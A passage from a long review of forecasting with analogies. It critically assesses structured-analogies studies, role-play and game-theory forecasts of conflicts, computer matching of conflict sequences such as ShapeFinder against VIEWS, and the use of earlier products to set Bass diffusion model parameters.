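Even on that question, analogies may not have helped much. In the unaided group, the nine more expert people missed by two weeks on average, while the 11 less expert people missed by 12, probably because a few of them guessed a very long time. Those who used analogies missed by about five weeks, whatever their expertise.

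Nikolopoulos and colleagues also compared group with individual work, and structured with unstructured methods. To check these broader comparisons, they repeated them ten times, each time leaving out a random 10% of the sample. The same methods performed better every time. This suggests that the results didn't depend on any single participant, but they still rest on a small number of questions.

The 20 experts in the analogies group produced only about 16 analogues for the laptop scheme and 15 for the parents' scheme, so many of the experts must have had none. Green and Armstrong had counted people with no analogue as unaided, whereas Nikolopoulos and colleagues kept them in the analogies group. This makes the later study a better test of what happens when an organisation gives experts the questionnaire, but a weaker test of how useful analogues are to people who have them.

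For each answer, the experts also gave a range that they thought was 90% likely to contain the outcome. The ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided judgment and 36% for analogies, so thinking about past cases did not make them less overconfident.

### Delphi and discussion groups

In a Delphi survey, experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The ten experts in this survey forecast in two rounds, and between rounds they saw the group's average, its highest and lowest forecasts, and the reasons for those two.

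The ten experts had a mean error of 69.4%, compared with 95.0% for the 20 people in the unaided group, but about three-quarters of that advantage existed before the experts saw any feedback. They made their first-round forecasts by unaided judgment, and the published errors for that round average 76%. They were therefore already more accurate than the unaided group, through skill or luck. The feedback reduced their error from 76% to 69%.

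A similar problem affects the discussion group, which had the best result. The researchers chose its five members for their high expertise. They met for three hours with an experienced facilitator. Each member first listed analogues and made a forecast alone, and then the group went through the process again aloud until they agreed. Their individual forecasts already had a mean error of 64%, and the discussion reduced it to 43%, a cut of about a third. Nikolopoulos and colleagues report a cut of 54.4%, but they measure it against the whole unaided group.

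Some of this third may come from averaging. If one person guesses 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, each is off by 10, but the midpoint of their guesses is exactly right. The researchers scored the discussion group on its joint forecast and everyone else, including the Delphi members, on the average of their individual errors. Averaging the 20 unaided forecasts before scoring them would have made the comparison fairer and required no new forecasts.

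The discussion itself may still have helped. The group ended up with three analogues for the laptop scheme and four for the parents' scheme, while the typical expert working alone had one or none. But this evidence comes from one group that answered five questions.

### Large projects

*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, by Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and Nikolopoulos, reports a test of MBA students with a few years of work experience. The students read a disguised description of a European space mission and chose one of five ranges for the share of its scientific objectives it would achieve. They first answered unaided, in five minutes. Two days later they spent 15 minutes on semi-structured analogies, and some days after that they met in groups of six or seven.

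The reported accuracy was 22.64% for unaided judgment, 27.27% for analogies and 57.14% for the groups, where guessing would give 20%. Litsiou and colleagues describe the step from unaided judgment to analogies as an improvement of around 20%. But the percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. The number of correct answers did not change, and accuracy rose only because some students missed the second session. (The paper gives 45 students for that session, which doesn't produce the published percentage.)

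The groups' reported accuracy matches four correct out of seven, although the paper mentions eight groups. If each group had been only as accurate as a student using analogies, the chance of four or more of the seven being right would have been about 9%. The groups were also answering the question for the third time, and they had laptops with internet access, so they could have looked up past missions.

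The questionnaire also included a worked example, the Apollo moon landing, with a similarity rating of 8 out of 10 and an outcome of 41–60% of objectives achieved. The correct answer for the target was 61–80%, so the example might well have misled students who couldn't think of an analogue.

*Forecasting the success of megaprojects with Judgmental Methods* (Litsiou, 2021), another doctoral thesis, reports the most favourable later result. Fifty master's students in project management answered six questions about a recreational facility in the centre of a large city, including how far it would exceed its budget and schedule and whether its funders would consider it a success. Analogies were more accurate than unaided judgment on all six. On one question the average error fell only from 20.5 to 20.0, but on another the share of correct answers rose from 54% to 66%. Across the six questions,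 analogies reduced error by an average of 24%.

However, the same students used both methods, always starting with unaided judgment, so a second look at the problem might have improved their answers even without analogies. Having half the students answer unaided twice would have shown whether this happened. Students who recalled more than one analogue were no more accurate than the rest, contrary to what Green and Armstrong had found.

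Litsiou then put the students into five discussion groups and five Delphi groups. Both kinds of group did better than individuals on most questions, but the comparison between the two kinds is very uncertain. For example, all five Delphi groups but only three of the five discussion groups correctly predicted whether the project manager would see the project as a success.

### The claim of a 40% error reduction

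In their 2018 review, *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green gave a much larger figure. They wrote that structured analogies had reduced error by about 40% on average, across ten comparisons from three studies: their own study of eight conflicts, the study of the two digital policies, and Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's 2012 study of box-office revenue for 19 unreleased films.

Armstrong and Green do not list the ten comparisons, but eight conflicts, one policy study and one film study would make ten. They report gains of 41% for the conflicts, 8% for the policies and more than 50% for the films. If the film figure is between 50% and 65%, the ten gains average 39% or 40%, so they probably calculated their average this way.

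Armstrong and Green describe structured analogies as "41% more accurate" than unaided judgment. That figure is roughly the relative increase in correct forecasts, from 32% to 46%, rather than the reduction in error, which is 21%. Replacing 41% with 21% lowers the average of the ten comparisons to 23% or 24%.

Even this lower average combines studies that tested different things. In the film study, raters chose similar films from a database, and the researchers adjusted the resulting forecasts for advertising and for whether the film was a sequel. They then compared the errors with those of regression models, not with those of unaided judgment. The study is encouraging evidence for analogies in general, but it did not test asking experts to recall analogies. The average also leaves out Savio's experiments, which would have lowered it.

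Other authors have repeated inflated figures. Litsiou and colleagues repeat the 40%. The review *Forecasting*, discussing the 2015 journal version of the digital policies study, gives 50% as the possible gain from structured analogies and discussion groups together. Nearly all of that gain came from the one discussion group, since analogies alone gained 8.4%.

### Why were the later gains smaller?

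| Test | People using analogies | Targets | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savio, undergraduates | 16 | 3 policies | +1% |
| Savio, officials | 4 | same 3 policies | +22% |
| Savio, postgraduates | 5 | 3 scrappage schemes | −1% |
| Savio, experts | 5 | same 3 schemes | −7% |
| Nikolopoulos and colleagues | 20 | 2 policies | −8% |
| Litsiou and colleagues | 44 | 1 space mission | −6% |
| Litsiou, master's students | 50 | 1 facility | −24% |

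*Error with semi-structured analogies compared with unaided judgment. The studies measured error in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. A few of Litsiou's 50 students appear to have used the full procedure.*

Dropping the fixed rule probably isn't the main reason later results differed. In the original study, the rule accounted for only four of the 14 points gained. When Savio compared the rule with the experts' own choices of range, the experts were right in 9 of 15 cases and the rule in 8. Among his postgraduates, the rule was right in 3 of 13 cases and the participants in 3 of 15. Litsiou reports somewhat better results for students who used the original procedure, but her percentages imply that there were only five of them.

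The kind of question seems to matter more. An expert may well remember that a takeover failed, but few people remember what percentage of drivers used a subsidy. Savio's students complained of this, and both his officials and the experts on the digital policies recalled few analogues. If the method works by getting people to compare several past cases, it can't help much when someone recalls none. But Savio's ten experts worked in the right field, and those who used analogies recalled at least one for every scheme, yet the gain was only 7%.

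Chance could also account for much of the difference. The seven tests cover only ten targets in total, and results for different targets often point in opposite directions. Most of the results in the table are compatible with either a true error reduction of 15% or no effect.

On the percentage measure, expertise made little difference to how accurately people forecast with analogies in the digital policies study. The less expert users of analogies had a mean error of 86%, and the more expert ones 89%. This mostly agrees with Green and Armstrong, who had found no benefit from experience, although Nikolopoulos and colleagues concluded that analogies work better when more expert people use them. Expertise made a large difference only to unaided judgment, where the mean error was 125% for less expert people and 59% for more expert people. The more expert people thus did better without analogies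 than with them, although there were only eight or nine people in each group.

The findings disagree more clearly about discussion. Green and Armstrong found that collaboration did not help, but groups did better in all the later studies. In the conflict study, experts talked to other people in whatever way they liked, whereas in the later ones a facilitator or team captain had the members pool their analogues and agree on an answer. The later groups were also mostly forecasting quantities, which can be averaged. A facilitated group that pools its analogues may well be worth the extra cost, but nobody has compared one with an equally expert group that discusses the problem without analogues.

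Few people have done this research. Green and Armstrong developed the method, ran the first test and wrote the review with the 40% figure. Nikolopoulos co-wrote the study of the digital policies, the paper on the space mission and, with Savio, the 2013 paper. The two theses overlap with that work. This overlap is no reason to distrust the results, several of which are unfavourable to the method, but the later studies share much of their design, including testing many people on very few targets. A search of arXiv found no independent replication from 2020 or later, though one may exist because forecasting researchers often publish elsewhere.

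## How do recalled analogies compare with other ways of forecasting conflicts?

Structured analogies predicted the outcomes of Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts more accurately than unaided judgment but less accurately than role-play, in which students act out the parties and their decision is the forecast. In Green's thesis, 62% of role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 45% of forecasts from structured analogies and about a third of those from game theorists.

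Researchers have also tried using past cases without relying on experts' memories. A forecaster can check how often each outcome occurred in a class of similar cases, or a computer can search historical records for close matches. Most tests of these methods used different questions and scoring methods, so their results can't be ranked against the 45% or the 62%.

### Role-play

Green calls his form of role-play *simulated interaction*. Each group of students reads about the conflict, takes the parts of the people involved, acts out their dealings with each other and produces one forecast. In Telco Takeover, for example, the students playing Localville's managers decide how to answer Expander's offer, and those playing Expander decide what to do if the answer is no.

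Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined the results for all eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
| Distribution Channel | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) |
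| Telco Takeover | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) |
| Zenith Investment | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| Personal Grievance | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) |
| Water Dispute | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) |
| Nurses Dispute | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Average | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) |

*Correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.*

Role-play was the most accurate of the three methods in every conflict. Students made both the unaided forecasts (31% accurate) and the role-play forecasts (62%), so expertise can't explain the gap.

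Structured analogies were right 46% of the time in Green and Armstrong's later and larger count, so role-play made about 30% fewer errors. Role-play was more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts, and the permutation test that Green and Armstrong used for their own results gives a one-tailed probability of 0.01. The evidence for preferring role-play to structured analogies is stronger than their evidence for preferring structured analogies to unaided judgment.

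Role-play led structured analogies by 21 to 32 points in five of the eight conflicts. In the other three, Water Dispute, 55% Pay Plan and Artists Protest, the two methods were within three points of each other. Those were also the conflicts where structured analogies had improved most on unaided judgment. Perhaps experts who know a good precedent can forecast about as accurately as role-play does, but they know one for only some conflicts. Eight conflicts are too few to confirm this.

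Green and Armstrong suggest that acting out a conflict helps because conflicts are too complex for people to think through realistically. The parties act and react many times and may change as a result, and there may be disputes within each side. Someone forecasting alone has to imagine all these steps, whereas role-players go through them.

An analogue gives the outcome of a dispute between other people, who had different offers and different reasons to refuse them, but leaves out the steps that led to it. In Telco Takeover, the real company's chairman was a large shareholder and the board was reluctant to sell. An earlier bank takeover can't show how such a board would respond to this offer, but students playing the board members have to respond to it. Their forecasts were right 40% of the time, compared with 8% for structured analogies.

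Green's results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Role-players worked in groups, and the study had no groups of students who only discussed the conflict and agreed on the most likely outcome. Later tests of analogies found that facilitated groups can do better than individuals for other reasons.

Role-play also takes more people. In the thesis, 492 participants produced 105 forecasts, or nearly five people per forecast. Single role-plays weren't very reliable, as almost four in ten gave the wrong answer. Green therefore took the most common outcome across all the role-plays of each conflict, which was right for seven of the eight conflicts. This required between 10 and 22 role-plays per conflict, or around 50 students or more. An organisation with easy access to students might still find this cheaper than finding five experts who know of similar cases.

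All these percentages may be too high for live conflicts. Green compiled the lists of possible decisions for six of the eight conflicts after they had ended, and he wrote the description of Personal Grievance after interviewing the three main people involved. Someone who knows the outcome may give it away unintentionally, for instance by including a detail that only later turned out to matter. Forecasters using the other methods worked from the same conflicts, so this problem affects the 62% figure more than the comparison between methods. Green called for research on conflicts that were still unresolved. The evidence for role-play comes from the same small group as the best evidence for structured analogies.

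### Game theorists

Game theorists scored lower than people expected. Green and Armstrong surveyed 77 people before giving talks, and their median estimates of accuracy were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play by novices.

Green first compared the methods in 2002, using five of the eight conflicts. Game theorists were right 28% of the time and unaided students 27%. In published comments, Erev and colleagues and Goodwin suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict. Green then checked which types researchers had chosen in five studies that used game theory to predict real conflicts. These included civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, disputes over shared resources, and rivalry between a few parties who know each other well. He added three conflicts of these types: Telco Takeover, Water Dispute and Personal Grievance.

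The game theorists averaged 39% accuracy on the new conflicts, compared with 26% on the old ones, a figure that includes Green's corrections to some of his coding. Unaided students also did better on the new conflicts, with 33% compared with 27%, so those conflicts may simply have been easier. The game theorists' accuracy also varied widely between conflicts, with six of eight forecasts right for Water Dispute and none of seven for Telco Takeover.

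Green's reply to his critics is only partly convincing. His categories are so broad that he counts Telco Takeover as the arrival of a new competitor because the bidder would be entering a new region. He concedes that some game theorists would not accept that their knowledge applies to these conflicts. He also quotes the economist Robert Wilson, who thought game theory could tell people what to take into account but not give specific answers to specific situations.

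Green acknowledges that there is also no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. The study therefore tested what people who know game theory predict after reading a short description, which is closer to unaided judgment than to game theory. Forecasts that took less than 40 minutes were right 34% of the time and those that took longer 30%, so extra thought did not seem to help. Experience did not help either, as game theorists with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time and the rest 29%, much like the conflict experts in the study of unaided judgment.

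### Imagining a hundred similar cases

Green and Armstrong tested whether taking the outside view improves people's forecasts even when the similar cases are imaginary. If it does, people would not need to recall real ones. They randomly assigned 52 university students to one of two versions of the question. Each student forecast four of the eight conflicts and had about 30 minutes for each.

One group had to pick the outcome that had occurred. The other had to imagine 100 situations similar to the one described and say how many would end in each outcome. For Telco Takeover, a student might answer that the bid would fail in 40, that the bidder would buy only the mobile business in 10, and that the takeover would succeed near the original price in 30 and at a price further from it in 20. Green and Armstrong counted the outcome with the highest number as the forecast.

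The group asked the frequency question and the other group were both right 33% of the time. The frequency group did better in four conflicts and worse in the other four. Half of its forecasts for Telco Takeover were right, compared with a quarter of the other group's, but for Personal Grievance it was right 11% of the time and the other group 46%. Many students also had trouble with the frequency question, and only 54% of the answers added up to 100. When Green and Armstrong excluded the answers that didn't, the frequency group's accuracy was 29%, compared with 32% for the other group.

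The likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the question gave the students no new information. They had to invent the 100 cases from the one in front of them, so their beliefs about that case would shape the others. Seymour Fox's answer to Kahneman was different because he knew of real teams that had given up or taken seven years. Thinking about a class of cases can help people recall such knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge they don't have.

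The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. No group received the outcomes of real similar conflicts, so the study couldn't test whether real outcomes improve forecasts when imagined ones don't. With about 90 forecasts in each group, it could also easily have missed a true gain of ten points. The scoring ignored most of what the frequency group wrote down. A student who assigned 90 of 100 cases to the wrong outcome got the same score as one who assigned 35 to it, so the question might have made students less overconfident without changing their scores.

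### Comparison classes in tournaments and prompts

In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probability of events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. For many of these events, a forecaster can find the record of a comparison class, such as how often leaders in similar positions have lost office within a year. Organisers usually score the forecasts with the *Brier score*. In its simplest form, this is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

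*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters who received less than an hour of training, which included advice on using comparison classes, had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of the control group. The gain is small but worthwhile for so little training. However, the training also covered several other topics, and the paper called for research into which parts had helped.

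In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues studied the reasons forecasters wrote down. The best forecasters used more comparison classes. They were also better at weighing conflicting views, so using comparison classes may be a sign of a careful forecaster rather than the cause of the accuracy. The same difficulty applies to Green and Armstrong's experts who listed several analogues.

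Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can give the same model the same question with and without an instruction to consider base rates (how often outcomes occur in a comparison class). The first study in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, while encouraging Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and revising it given the evidence) made the forecasts clearly worse.

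Much stronger models have since replaced these and may respond differently. But the small gain is consistent with the experiment on students. Telling forecasters to use base rates doesn't give them the figures, so it can only help those who know the relevant ones or can look them up, and would otherwise have ignored them.

### Matching sequences of events by computer

A computer can search every case on record and apply the same measure of similarity to all of them. D'Orazio, Yonamine and Schrodt (2011), in *Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset*, point out that analysts already do roughly this when they compare current events with past sequences and predict the same outcome as in the closest match. The researchers wanted to know whether the weeks before a conflict look alike from one country to another.

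The study used news reports about 29 Asian countries, which software had turned into records of who did what to whom. It covered only the 15 countries that had at least one month of conflict between 1998 and 2010, because peace is too easy to predict in countries like New Zealand. Each week's data consisted of counts of four kinds of event: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. Events between governments and rebels were counted separately from events between rebels and other people. This gave eight numbers per week, so a 12-week sequence is a table of 8 by 12 numbers.

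The simplest way to compare two sequences is to add up the differences between them in each week. This works badly if the same thing happens slightly later in one country. For example, one country might have 1, 2 and 5 events in its third, fourth and fifth weeks, and another might have the same numbers a week later. A week-by-week comparison treats these as different. D'Orazio and colleagues therefore also used a version of the *Levenshtein distance*, a measure common in spell-checkers, which adds only a small penalty for shifting one sequence by a week.

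D'Orazio and colleagues compared all pairs among 53 sequences that preceded conflict and 113 that preceded continued peace. The peaceful sequences closely resembled each other, mostly because very little happened in them. Those before conflicts varied so much that the statistical model correctly identified only 14% to 19% of the pairs in which both sequences preceded conflict, compared with 83% to 87% of the pairs in which both preceded peace. They concluded that escalation does not follow consistent patterns across countries and periods.

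This suggests that earlier conflicts are a poor guide to the start of a new one, at least when the resemblance has to show up in counts of reported events. D'Orazio and colleagues therefore stopped using past conflicts as the standard of comparison. Instead, they averaged 120 peaceful sequences and treated a country's distance from this average as a warning sign.

On average, this method caught over 60% of the conflicts and correctly classified more than 80% of the peaceful sequences. However, the test used about two peaceful sequences for every one that led to conflict, while the full data set had 3,984 peaceful sequences and only 53 that led to conflict. If the method caught 60% of those 53 and gave false alarms for 20% of the peaceful sequences, it would produce about 32 correct alarms and 800 false ones. The researchers also split the data at random instead of by date, so the model could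 be trained on events from 2009 and tested on events from 2003.

False alarms are a problem for other methods too. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues applied a well-known regression model of civil war to the decade after its data ended. The model uses characteristics of countries instead of matching sequences. With a warning threshold of 10%, it caught 15 of the 33 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009 and gave 256 false alarms.

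### Matching records of deaths

Computer matching has done better at forecasting the course of conflicts already under way. *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* (Chadefaux, 2022) compared a country's recent monthly deaths with past sequences from elsewhere. Its forecasts had a lower squared error than the benchmark in a forecasting competition. But the model gave some weight to every past sequence, even those that barely resembled the target, so its forecasts were mostly flat and missed rises and falls.

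*The Geometry of Instability*, Schincariol's doctoral thesis (2026), describes a successor called ShapeFinder, which he developed with Hannah Frank and Chadefaux. For country-level forecasts, it works as follows.

1. Take the country's monthly deaths from fighting that involves a government, over the last ten months.
2. Rescale them so that only the shape of the curve matters and not the number of deaths.
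3. Compare this shape with every stretch of 8 to 12 months in the records of all countries since 1989.
4. Keep the close matches, relaxing the standard if necessary until there are at least five.
5. Look up what happened in the 12 months after each match, put similar continuations into groups, and use the average of the largest group as the forecast.

Step 3 uses *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses one sequence to fit another. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 3, 1 both rise and then fall. They can't be compared month by month because their lengths differ, but time warping can line up their peaks.

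ShapeFinder can match conflicts that have different causes. Schincariol's opening example pairs the start of the Second Congo War with that of the Bosnian War. Deaths in both rose, paused and then rose much further, although the Congo war followed a president's break with his foreign allies and the Bosnian war followed a declaration of independence. A historian might well reject this analogy, but ShapeFinder's forecasts rely only on similar curves continuing in similar ways.

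Two findings give good reason to think that similar sequences continue in similar ways. Replacing the matches with randomly chosen past sequences made the forecasts clearly worse. In a later study of smaller areas, sequences that resembled each other more closely generally had more similar continuations. Few studies of analogies have tested this assumption so directly.

The researchers also excluded any match whose following 12 months overlapped with the period they were forecasting. This kept them from using analogues from after the event, which may have inflated the scores for structured analogies.

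### How the matcher compares with VIEWS

The main benchmark is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which combines many models using data on conflict history, economies and political institutions. Schincariol and his co-authors compared its forecasts for 2022 and 2023 with analogy-based ones. Each year's forecasts used data up to the end of the previous year.

VIEWS had the lower squared error, while ShapeFinder better captured rises and falls in deaths. A combination that took about two-thirds of its forecasts from ShapeFinder and the rest from VIEWS did better than either on both measures. It used ShapeFinder when the pattern had occurred more than three times before and at least half of those cases continued in a similar way. It used VIEWS when past cases were too few or too varied.

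This result is useful but weaker than the claim in the thesis abstract that ShapeFinder outperforms complex models with hundreds of variables. At the country level, ShapeFinder used alone wins only on the second measure, which the researchers designed. They chose settings that rewarded bold but reasonable forecasts of an invented series, though they report that other settings did not change the main findings. They had good reason to want a new measure, because squared error did not significantly distinguish VIEWS from a model that always predicts zero deaths.

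Combined forecasts also often beat the individual forecasts that go into them. In an earlier VIEWS competition, the average of all the entries was significantly better than the average single entry, according to *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The success of the combination therefore shows that ShapeFinder adds something to VIEWS, but doesn't show that matching is the better method.

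Green and Armstrong's structured-analogies forecasts were most accurate when they used only the closest analogue. In one of the checks on ShapeFinder, however, using only the best one, three or five matches made the forecasts significantly worse than averaging the largest group, which contained 66 cases on average. The findings probably differ because the analogues come from different sources. An expert may remember one good case and two poor ones, so using all three makes the forecast worse. A computer searching thousands of sequences will find many good matches, and the closest may be closest only by chance.

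ShapeFinder does best where sustained fighting has risen and fallen several times, as in Afghanistan, Colombia and the Philippines. It tends to forecast too many deaths where there has been a single small peak, as in Spain or Papua New Guinea, partly because it ignores scale and treats a rise from 2 deaths to 10 as the same shape as a rise from 2,000 to 10,000. ShapeFinder is also sensitive to errors in the records. An earlier version of the data put 30,000 deaths in Ethiopia on one day when they had occurred over five months, which would have created a huge false peak.

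*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) applied the same approach to a map of Africa and the Middle East, divided into squares about 55 km across. This version matches how violence spreads over an area as well as its course over time, and forecasts six months ahead. For the Kenya-Somalia border, for instance, it found similar patterns in Algeria, Egypt and the area around Mali and Niger. In the first half of 2023, 7 squares along that border had more than seven deaths each, while VIEWS had predicted 19 such squares and ShapeFinder 8.

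Over four half-years in 2022 and 2023, ShapeFinder had a lower error than VIEWS in more than 62% of about 6,000 squares, though many of the differences were small. It also came closer to the total number of deaths in wider conflict zones. Most of its advantage came from places where VIEWS predicted too much violence. When deaths more than tripled, both methods predicted too few.

ShapeFinder had two advantages in this comparison. VIEWS was designed to forecast up to 36 months ahead, and Schincariol acknowledges that it might have done much better if its developers had optimised it for six months. VIEWS also made its forecasts before the test periods began, whereas Schincariol ran ShapeFinder on those periods afterwards. This was still an out-of-sample test, because he chose ShapeFinder's settings using data from 2021, before the test periods.

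Forecasts made in advance would allow a fairer comparison. According to PRIO, the 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge collected such forecasts from 13 research institutions, covering July 2024 to June 2025. A live version of ShapeFinder has been producing monthly forecasts for more than a year, and Schincariol reports that it has performed well.

Explicit matching competes with other models that learn from the same records. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports new best results on several tasks with a model that uses only past patterns of conflict in map squares. The test covered the last 36 months of data up to December 2019. These results support the idea that the history of violence contains much of the information needed to forecast it, but they don't show that a forecaster has to pick out individual analogues. The main attraction of matching may be that users can see which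 past cases a forecast came from and judge their relevance.

None of this helps much with new conflicts. If a country has had no deaths in the previous ten months, ShapeFinder predicts none for the next 12. This is right for the 86% of such records that stay at zero, but it misses every new outbreak. The version for smaller areas can predict violence in a quiet square within an active zone, but not outside active zones, where about 10% of later deaths occurred. An expert could recall how other peaceful countries went to war, though D'Orazio and colleagues' results suggest that the warning signs would often differ.

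## How are earlier products used to set the parameters of a diffusion model?

A company about to launch a product has no sales record for a program like ShapeFinder to match. The company can instead use an earlier product's parameters, assuming that people will adopt both products at about the same pace.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass published the model in 1969. It covers first purchases only, so a household that replaces its television doesn't count twice. It has three parameters:

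- *m* is the number of people who will eventually adopt the product.
- *p*, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so independently, for example after seeing an advertisement.
- *q*, the coefficient of imitation, measures how much that rate rises as other people adopt.

If Y people have adopted so far, the number of new adopters per year is

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y).

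Here m − Y is the number of people still to adopt, and Y/m is the share who already have. Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. At launch, people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once a tenth of the market has adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.1, or 6.8% a year, and at the halfway point it is 22%. The rate keeps climbing, but it applies to fewer people. Sales therefore rise from 3% of m a year at launch to 11% at the halfway point, and fall to 3.7% when a tenth of the market is left.

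Solving the equation gives the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)).

If q is larger than p, sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), at a rate of m(p + q)²/(4q) a year. Otherwise, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, as they do for blockbuster films, according to Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn in *The Bass Model*.

The values 0.03 and 0.38 are averages from Sultan, Farley and Lehmann's 1990 review of published studies, as Albers confirms in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (2004). The table compares a product with these values to one with the same p but stronger imitation.

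| | q = 0.38 | q = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak sales | 6.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Sales rate at the peak | 11% of m a year | 17.5% of m a year |
| Adopted after 1 year | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Adopted after 5 years | 33% | 55% |
| Adopted after 10 years | 81% | 97% |

*Both columns use p = 0.03.*

Adoption of the two products is hard to tell apart after a year, but with 10 million eventual adopters, the first needs factory capacity for 1.1 million units a year at its peak and the second for 1.75 million. A manufacturer that borrows q from the wrong product may build a factory of the wrong size before it notices the error.

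Bass reported in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) that his model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when he applied it to past data on eleven products. He also forecast colour television sales, which peaked in 1968 as he had predicted, according to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?*. But American shops had sold colour sets since 1954, so he was forecasting sales of a product already on the market.

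### Estimating the size of the market

If a product already has sales, a forecaster can estimate all three parameters by fitting the curve to its sales record. Lilien and colleagues say this takes at least four observations. Before launch there are no sales to fit, so at least some of the parameters have to come from other products.

Most researchers take only p and q from earlier products. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) explains that analogues are unlikely to give a reliable m because market sizes change over time. Two products can spread at the same pace even if one has ten times as many buyers. Forecasters therefore usually estimate m from surveys of potential customers, population statistics or managers' judgment.

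Survey results need adjusting because many people who say they will buy a product never do. One set of weights that Goodwin and colleagues mention counts each person in the group most likely to buy as 0.96 of a buyer and each person in the next group as 0.36. With 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second, the forecaster counts 168 buyers instead of 300. Forecasters can estimate such weights from what people said about earlier products and whether they then bought them, so m may depend on analogues too.

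People also find it hard to say whether they would buy something unlike anything they know. Albers recalls that the German operator T-Mobile first thought only business people would need mobile phones and did not foresee that millions of teenagers would buy them.

Kivirinta, Ali-Vehmas and colleagues (2004) show how rough an estimate of m can be. In *Forecasting Market Demand for Mobile Broadcast Services in Finland*, a student project for a telecoms company, they estimated how many Finns would eventually watch broadcast television on a phone. They assumed one device for each family with children (12% of the population), each teenager and young adult (32%), and each remaining household (19%). They then reduced the total of 63% by a tenth to allow for poor coverage, leaving 2.95 million people.

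They gave this figure a margin of error of only 5%, then found in simulations that uncertainty about q affected the forecast far more than uncertainty about m. That finding depends heavily on the 5% margin, which is much too narrow for an estimate based on a small trial and a series of guesses.

An error in m scales the whole curve up or down. Even if analogues give exactly the right p and q, a company that expects 10 million adopters when the true number is 8 million will forecast sales 25% too high in every year, although it will predict the timing of the peak correctly. The MMAPE, the average error as a percentage of mean sales, is then also 25%.

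### Choosing the analogues

The simplest way to choose an analogue is to ask managers which earlier product the new one most resembles. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, warn that people may pick a product because it is recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar. The first analogue they think of may also keep influencing them after someone suggests a better one. Green and Armstrong tried to prevent this with a questionnaire that made experts look for several cases.

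Forecasters can use published averages of p and q instead of choosing individual products. Some researchers give averages for groups such as electrical appliances and agricultural equipment, and others for just two groups, consumer and industrial products. The averages are easy to use and smooth out the peculiarities of any one product. But a group as broad as "consumer products" includes both refrigerators and video recorders, which spread at very different speeds.

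In 1985, Thomas proposed a method between these two. The forecaster scores earlier products for similarity to the new one and keeps the most similar. Thomas listed 25 factors for this comparison, covering the economic setting, buyers' behaviour, the marketing strategy and the nature of the innovation. The forecaster then averages the selected products' p and q, giving more weight to products that share more of the features consumers value in the new one. Goodwin and colleagues object that many of the factors are vague and that the weights require either an expensive survey or further expert judgment. They later used 13 factors of their own that were more concrete, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average consumer would have to work to buy it.

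According to Albers, Bayus (1993), in *High-Definition Television*, grouped earlier products by their p, q, m and price trends, then asked managers what mix of the groups would best describe high-definition television. Because the product was not yet on sale, Bayus could only check his forecasts against other people's. Three sales forecasts had already been published, and they differed widely.

Averaging p and q across earlier products can misplace the peak in sales, because its timing depends on the ratio between them. Albers illustrates this with the video recorder, which he treats as 40% colour television, 30% radio and 30% telephone answering machine. In his data, those products' sales peaked in their fourth, tenth and seventh years, for a weighted average of 6.7 years. But the weighted averages of p and q are 0.014 and 0.674, which put the peak at 5.6 years. Colour television's p is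 almost six times as high as that of the other two products, which raises the average p and makes the predicted peak earlier.

Albers therefore recommends averaging features of the sales curves. He averages the year of the peak and peak-year sales as a share of all sales up to then, then calculates the p and q that match those averages. This gave a much better fit for the video recorder, whose sales peaked in the seventh year. However, he already knew the video recorder's sales when he chose the weights, so the example shows that the averaging problem is real but doesn't show how well his method forecasts.

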